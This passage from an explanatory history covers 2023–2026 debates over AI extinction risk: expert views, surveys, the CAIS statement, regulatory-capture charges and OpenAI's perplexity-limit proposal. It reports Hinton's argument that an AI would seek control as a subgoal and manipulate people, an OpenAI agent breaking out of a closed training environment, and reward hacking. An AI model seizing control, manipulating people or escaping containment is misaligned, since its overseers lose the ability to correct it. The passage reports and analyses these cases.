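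Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Two days after the *Times* article, he told a conference why he had changed his mind, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet by his estimate they know about a thousand times as much as any one person. He concluded that digital systems might have a better way of learning than brains do. Identical copies of a model can also run on many machines, and "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it", while a person who understands quantum mechanics can pass it on only by slow and painful teaching. Hinton added that digital minds have an immortality that is "not for us", because they can outlast their hardware if another machine runs the same instructions.

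The point about copying is stronger than the comparison of knowledge, because it follows from how computers work and does not depend on any estimate. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its wide knowledge does not show that it learns more from each example than a brain does.

Hinton used a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence to explain why a more capable machine would be dangerous. He argued that people will want AI systems to set their own intermediate goals, and that a system that does so will soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". It would not need a body, because it could learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people into acting for it. Hinton offered no remedy. He thought that it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, given the competition between companies and between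 countries. His one hopeful thought was that everyone had a reason to cooperate, because everyone would lose if AI took over.

### Why his warning carried further

Most of this was familiar to readers of LessWrong. A month before, people in the White House briefing room had laughed at Yudkowsky's version of it. The Christian Science Monitor noted that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but that concerns from inside the research community were drawing particular attention. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* said Hinton was important because he had worked on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed, and "he's ultimately been proven right". Newspapers already had a nickname for him, "the godfather of AI", and a simple story about an inventor who regretted his invention. He had also given up a senior post, so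 it was hard to accuse him of advertising his employer's products.

Hinton's record was good evidence about what neural networks could learn to do, but weaker evidence about how societies or superhuman machines would behave. Other experts said so at once. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture behind ChatGPT and ran an AI company in which Hinton had invested, told the Associated Press that such fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". In the same article, carried by Fortune, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, asked why Hinton, during his decade of influence at Google, had not spoken up when the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru.

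### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio told the Associated Press that week that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. He considered himself more optimistic, though, and thought that just saying "We're doomed" would not help. He had not taken a job with a technology company, and had warned for years about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs. That spring, his main concern was still cyberattacks, disinformation and damage to democracy.

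Bengio had known the extinction argument since at least 2019, when he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that he understood the argument but did not act on it because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main missing piece. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing and more or better data, without any new principle. He had also spent two years on a method of his own that might close the rest of the gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

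Bengio also accepted Hinton's point about copying. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and computers can exchange information many orders of magnitude faster. He therefore expected a machine with human-level principles of intelligence to become superhuman almost automatically. He then read more of the safety research and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a machine controllable.

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks the danger into four statements and invites readers to put a probability on each:

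- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even so, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]. The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who gives A, B and C 50% each and D 80% gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. The inputs are guesses, so the result is no more reliable than they are, but two people who disagree can use the formula to find out which probabilities they disagree about.

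Bengio argued that scientists and decision-makers should treat uncertainty differently, though he did not claim to know that catastrophe was likely. His example was a disagreement between physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. The example favours Bengio because the chain reaction proved possible, but people who cite failed predictions of doom can also choose examples that favour their side.

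### LeCun's rejection

LeCun agreed that machines would one day exceed human intelligence, though he thought current ones still lacked important elements. He disputed the claim that people would lose control of such machines. Karl von Wendt, a writer on LessWrong, summarized LeCun's position point by point in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), though he called himself "heavily biased" towards the other side.

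LeCun saw no link between intelligence and the wish to dominate. He had argued for years that evolution gave people and other social animals that wish, and that a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. He expected engineers to make AI docile, to improve it step by step, and not to release an unsafe superintelligence. If criminals misused AI, he argued, the "good guys" would have better AI. He put the risk of extinction from AI at about that of an asteroid strike. He thought excessive caution would deprive humanity of the technology's benefits, and he wanted developers to publish their models openly so that many people could work on them.

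Hinton's subgoal argument directly challenges the first of these claims, since a machine might seek control as a means to some other goal, without any wish to dominate. LeCun's answer has to be that engineers can choose and test the goals well enough to prevent this. Bengio doubted that they could, pointing out in his FAQ that societies have tried for centuries to write down what they want as law, and corporations still find loopholes. To the claim that nobody would build something so dangerous, he replied that a few people with violent or misguided intentions would be enough. He agreed that good AI could help defend against bad AI, but only if people first learned to make safe AI and no single developer jumped far ahead of the defenders.

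LeCun's strongest argument was that engineers have made most technologies safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them, and that in 2023 nobody had a superhuman system to examine. Bengio had once made the same argument, asking how anyone could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, but he now thought that the mass use of ChatGPT had taken AI well past that stage. The two men therefore disagreed mostly about whether serious failures would come early enough, and be small enough, to learn from.

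### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated each other on 22 June 2023 at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued for the motion with Bengio, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to the ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell) argued against it with LeCun.

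The two opponents of the motion had different reasons. Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human level for a long time and had no will of its own. She called the fears "ungrounded speculations" that drew attention away from real harms, and argued that a truly superintelligent machine would understand what people meant. One reader of von Wendt's account regretted that nobody on stage gave the standard reply, that such a machine would understand but might not care. LeCun, by contrast, expected superhuman AI and trusted people to build it well.

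Tegmark put the risk above 10% and pressed his opponents for numbers. When LeCun compared it to the risk from asteroids, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at about one in 100 million. Mitchell declined to give a figure. Bengio mentioned a range of 10 to 50%, which von Wendt at first recorded as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

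Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. An early count gave 61% to 39%, and the final one 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) therefore records a win for LeCun and Mitchell by a swing of three points. Munk Debates (2023) also said in a notice that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, which does not follow, because people may have moved in both directions and cancelled each other out. Since some of the audience may never have voted by email, a three-point swing is hardly evidence that anyone won. The first vote does show that about two thirds of a paying audience in Toronto already took the danger seriously.

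### How typical were they?

The best evidence on other researchers comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the group invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It offered $50 for a reply, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

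The main question was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." Random groups of respondents answered either this question or one of two variants. One variant replaced "future AI advances" with human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the other added a limit of 100 years.

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
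| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 10% or more. That range includes answers to a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current pace.

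Hinton and Bengio were therefore more alarmed than the typical researcher, but LeCun, with a figure close to zero, was also far from typical. Many researchers had also come to expect faster progress. The survey's combined forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, but the median answers on extinction were the same as in 2022. Bengio became afraid largely because he came to think the machines were close, while the profession as a whole shortened its forecasts without becoming more afraid.

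These numbers are imprecise and vary with the wording of the question. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second version should have received a lower estimate than the first, but it received a higher one. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116 instead of 2047. They also cite a study by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

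Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also means that part of the headline figure comes from people guessing about a question they had hardly considered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

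Who is asked matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the first question to people attending a talk at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50%. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results a year later. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is well above the 35% of 2023, but the earlier respondents were asked which speed would make them most optimistic, so comparing the two figures does not cleanly measure change.

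### What it did to their lives and careers

On 31 May 2023 a BBC headline announced that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he had never said so to the BBC or anyone else. A trade newsletter repeated the line anyway, in *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*. He had told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging for people inside the field, especially those who had built their identity on doing something useful. He later told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. In his essay he wrote about his grandson, then 20 months old, and said that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. Hinton said in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months.

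Bengio thought so many colleagues dismissed the danger partly because they wanted to see their own work as good. He added that his own thinking was probably biased too, and asked people on both sides to stop making overconfident statements. This was wise, because a researcher may ignore a danger to protect a career, or exaggerate it after staking a reputation on the warning.

The three men's careers soon diverged. Hinton gave interviews and advised students to work on keeping AI under control, since far more people were working on making it better. He won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio moved his research towards the risks of AI and became chair of the International AI Safety Report, a regular evidence review backed by some 30 governments. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own. The change did not harm his standing,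 and he recently became the first person to pass a million citations on Google Scholar, according to Nature's *It keeps me awake at night*. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to start a company, because he believed large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

More of the less famous researchers found work in AI safety, but their jobs were not always secure. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and the company disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and moved to Anthropic.

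Junior researchers who worried about future AI also had reason to expect some stigma from colleagues. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

By 2026 that had changed, at least inside the leading companies. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research if necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned and wrote that neither was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Days later a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans"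 above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hinton had felt that he must leave Google before he could talk freely, but three years later some researchers were saying much the same while still employed by AI companies.

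### Progress since 2023

Hinton and Bengio were right that AI would advance quickly, and most of their colleagues underestimated its pace. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. Even in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts on one forecasting panel gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

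This counts heavily against Melanie Mitchell's expectation that AI would stay below human level for a long time. It counts less against LeCun, who had always expected superhuman machines. But he had also predicted that large language models would soon be obsolete, and in late 2026 the strongest systems were still built around them.

The advance makes statement A of Bengio's four much more likely. It does not by itself show whether someone will give such a system a catastrophic goal, whether its makers will lose control of it, or whether defences would hold. Humanity's survival so far does not support LeCun's position either, because Hinton and Bengio, like Yudkowsky, were warning about more capable systems. Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, found the newest evidence alarming. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*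 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His judgement deserves attention, but it concerns systems that do not yet exist.

AI companies are starting to pursue the self-improvement that I. J. Good described. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that AI systems' current skills in programming, mathematics and research make this plausible for the first time, and that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out.

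## The one-sentence statement on extinction risk, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific demand and was solely about extinction, a word the March pause letter had not used.

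### How the statement came about

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, has told Canadian members of parliament that he initiated the statement. He had worried about extinction since 2012, when he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures, and he went to study under Bengio hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry. He found that hardly anyone had thought about it. For most of his time in the field, he said, the subject was taboo and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

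The center gave a similar reason for publishing. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that concerns about the most severe risks were difficult to voice and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher who fears extinction but expects colleagues to scoff will probably keep quiet, and so will colleagues in the same position. A public list of names can reassure all of them at once. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

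The center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. The center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This kept out false names like those that had appeared on the March letter.

### Why it named no remedy

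Hendrycks wanted a text that people could sign even if they disagreed about what the danger was or how to reduce it. He told Roose that the center had decided against "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". The pause letter had contained such a list, and many of its signatories had disliked parts of it. The new statement was short enough for Meyer (2023) to quote in full, as he noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

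The short text made each signature more informative in one respect. People could sign the March letter because they worried about disinformation or lost jobs, and many did, but nobody could honestly sign the May statement without thinking that extinction from AI was at least possible and deserved serious effort. The statement did not commit signers to a probability, so someone who put the chance at 1% could sign beside someone who put it at 90%. It also did not specify how AI might cause extinction. The center's own list of dangers had eight categories, ranging from chemical weapons designed with AI to machines that people could no longer control.

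Readers could learn very little from the signatures about what the signatories wanted done. DW noted that the statement did not explain how to reduce the risk or who should be responsible. Krueger now wants governments to slow or pause AI development internationally, and has suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international oversight while his company kept building AI. Both men could sign the same sentence, so politicians could not take it as support for any particular law.

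### Who signed

Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both texts, but the biggest difference between the lists was in support from company leaders. Few people from the leading laboratories had signed the March letter. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not, but all three signed the May statement, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and executives from Microsoft and Google. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, came first on the list. Elon Musk, whose name had dominated the March coverage, did not sign.

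So was Meta. The center's press release pointed out that none of the company's leaders had signed, and LeCun's name was missing too.

Many signatories worked outside the industry. They included professors at Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and Martin Hellman, a pioneer of modern cryptography. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Railton, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and the singer Grimes signed too. The center had collected far fewer names than the Future of Life Institute, but a larger share were people whose opinions on the subject were respected.

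### The headlines and the White House

The center's press release began "Top AI Scientists Warn", but news organisations mostly put the executives first. *The New York Times* had "Industry Leaders Warn" in its headline, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Leaders Warn of ‘Risk of Extinction’ From the Technology* (2023) opened with chief executives. Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023), for ABC News, began with "hundreds of business leaders and public figures" and then named Altman and Hassabis. These reports were accurate, and the executives were the real news, because most of the scientists had no product to sell and some had already spoken out. But a story about manufacturers who fear their own product leads readers to ask about motives much more than a story about worried professors would have.

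The headlines also made the claim a little stronger. The statement compares priorities and does not call AI as dangerous as nuclear war. ABC wrote in its headline that AI poses a risk of extinction "like pandemics and nuclear war", and opened the article with a "threat of mass extinction". The center's own press release had a similar headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose was more careful and wrote that the technology "might one day" pose such a threat.

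The White House briefing that day began with the danger of a US debt default, according to Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young* (2023). When a reporter brought up the statement, Jean-Pierre would not say whether President Biden believed that mismanaged AI could lead to extinction. She called AI "one of the most powerful technologies that we see currently in our time" and said the administration took reducing its risks seriously, as Politico's West Wing newsletter reported in *AI will kill us all* (2023). She had said almost as much in March about Yudkowsky's prediction, although the warning now came from people Biden had met at the White House earlier in May. In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded more warmly.

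### Why would the executives sign?

Some journalists suspected that the statement was advertising. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that Altman had a commercial reason to talk this way. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his line that "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". A product that might end the world would have to be powerful, and powerful products attract investors. Alex Kantrowitz, another technology writer, suspected a political purpose, noting that the center's funding was opaque and wondering whether the campaign was connected with the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation in the past, which gave them a say when politicians wrote it.

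Open Philanthropy had already disclosed a grant of about $5 million to the center, so the center's funding was less mysterious than Kantrowitz thought. The grant does not settle every question about the funding, though, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy spends, had also invested in Anthropic.

Kantrowitz's suspicion reflects a common worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. An established company can afford lawyers, audits and safety tests that would ruin a newcomer. Altman had told a Senate committee two weeks earlier that he favoured government licences for makers of the most powerful models, and his company would have been among the first to qualify.

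The charge could be true without anyone lying. An executive may sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules about future superintelligence to rules about products already on sale, because rules about the future cost the company nothing this year. Altman's behaviour fitted this pattern. He asked for regulation in Washington while threatening to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned AI law, which he thought went too far. He then partly took the threat back.

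Defenders of the statement replied that most signatories had nothing to gain from licences. A professor had started it, and the scientists saw it before the companies did. This is a good answer to the claim that the industry invented the fear, but the executives may still have had their own reasons for signing.

Their earlier statements are better evidence. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Hendrycks's phrase "coming-out" was therefore misleading in his case. Shane Legg, who also signed, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five years before Anthropic existed, although that paper dealt with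 accidents in general rather than extinction. These men did not make up the danger to sell chatbots. But a sincere fear can still be useful to a company, and from the beginning it helped OpenAI attract researchers and donors who shared it.

OpenAI had also proposed limiting regulation to the strongest systems. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post published the week before the statement, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. This exemption would have covered most small competitors, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture, but also every product OpenAI was then selling. The three also wrote that people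 around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this.

The sceptics' motives can be suspect too. Meta planned to give its models away, and licences would have made that harder, so LeCun's scepticism suited his employer just as Altman's alarm suited OpenAI, though LeCun had held his views for years.

### What the companies did about actual bills

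If the executives wanted rules that would keep out competitors, we would expect them to have supported such rules when legislators proposed them. The first serious test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans and a way to shut models down, but only from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it.

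OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker powers for the state to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

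OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable in itself, but the company did not support strict ones. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring official approval before releasing a model would be disastrous, although he had recommended licences to the Senate in 2023. That August Brockman helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, opposed a plan in Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years. In September 2025 it endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, a milder successor that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. About two weeks after Newsom signed the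 bill, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

This record counts against the simplest version of the capture theory. OpenAI fought a bill that applied only to the largest developers, and the bills Anthropic accepted would have imposed costs on Anthropic and its main rivals while sparing small start-ups. OpenAI is harder to defend against the charge that its warnings committed it to little, because it had asked for strict standards for the most powerful systems and then resisted a law that came fairly close to that description. It still kept issuing warnings, and Rediff (2025) reported another that November, about the "downsides" of superintelligence and the need to study safety.

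### The proposal to limit superintelligence, November 2026

Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and cross each only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They argued that the rules had to be shared so that careful companies would not fall behind.

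The Future of Life Institute had used the same argument for a joint pause in March 2023, when Altman did not sign. The institute had suggested measuring models by the computation used to train them. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. If the model gives probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is

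exp(−average of log *p*).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*) and had published the loss of 13 OpenAI models. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. At that rate, a limit near the present level would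 soon hold OpenAI back.

Publishing the figures is some evidence of sincerity. Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanked the company for accepting "a real cost". But a graph of rapidly accelerating progress may also please investors. OpenAI also reported that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models that September, after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment. That pause would have cost more than signing any statement, though outsiders have only the company's word for how much.

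The proposal does not bind OpenAI. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2023 Altman and Brockman had at least wanted an international agency, and Altman still sought government involvement in September 2026, when he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards between countries. A limit that moves when safeguards improve can still stop a company whose safeguards do not improve, so Downes (2026) was too harsh in *People must remain in control of the future* in calling the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". But someone outside the company has to judge the safeguards, and OpenAI has not proposed anyone.

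The plan would be a strange way to shut out competitors, because a common limit stops the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up.

Other critics wanted limits but doubted the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thought a cap on perplexity would be good but worse than other ways of slowing progress. Their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* noted that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit without being less intelligent. Pachocki himself had listed the difficulty of comparing companies among the problems, and OpenAI had measured its models on its own private code.

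Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, AI systems must not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight. But he objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and behave as its makers want. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

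A limit on pretraining alone would therefore encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan had reason to worry about that, because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, such as reward hacking. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster when the limit rose. Anthropic objected that its competitor's plan would restrain companies too little.

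## The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many researchers in the AI ethics camp thought both open letters of 2023 were about the wrong subject. They argued that talk of extinction drew attention and money away from the harm AI was already doing. Two political scientists later tested this claim, which they called the "distraction hypothesis". The same critics usually also argued that the danger was imaginary and that talking about it served the AI companies. The three claims need separate answers, because a company may profit from warnings even if the danger is real, and the warnings may not distract anyone even if it is imaginary.

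### The case against the letters

On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth co-author of "Stochastic Parrots" replied jointly to the pause letter, which had cited that 2021 paper on language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

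Saying that the letter addressed "none" of the present harms was too strong, since it included questions about propaganda and lost jobs. But it did not mention the workers traumatised by filtering the models' output, or the artists whose work was taken by companies to train the models.

Gebru and colleagues also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" let companies avoid responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for their products' output. They argued that the race to build larger models was a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change, so society did not simply have to adapt to AI. The Future of Life Institute also believed people could stop the race, so the two sides were closer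 on this point than the tone of the reply suggests.

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, gave a longer list of harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in August 2023. The list included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives a stock answer to any question, and denied that such systems could reason. They also complained that because OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, nobody could check its claim that the model solved problems absent from that data.

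That complaint was fair in 2023. AI has since proved new theorems, so it cannot have copied the proofs, and the comparison with a toy no longer works. People may still keep control of systems that reason, but critics now need a different argument for that. Bender has not changed her view. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she argues that current tools share little with the thinking machines of fiction. In the Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes the companies' warnings as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

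In June 2023 the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who had helped found the Cambridge centre, wrote a reply. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the editors' view that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

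The point about investment is plausible. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) add in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that extinction warnings help the media sell frightening stories, and that well-meaning academics may unwittingly serve corporate interests. The point about regulation has held up less well, because people who feared extinction backed California's Senate Bill 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

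Other critics accepted more of the safety camp's concerns. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* treats misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs as real problems that the pause letter misdescribed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May statement, asked whether its signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and argued that if so, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. Yudkowsky had demanded almost exactly that two months earlier. The question was more awkward for Altman and Amodei because they were still building AI systems.

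### TESCREAL

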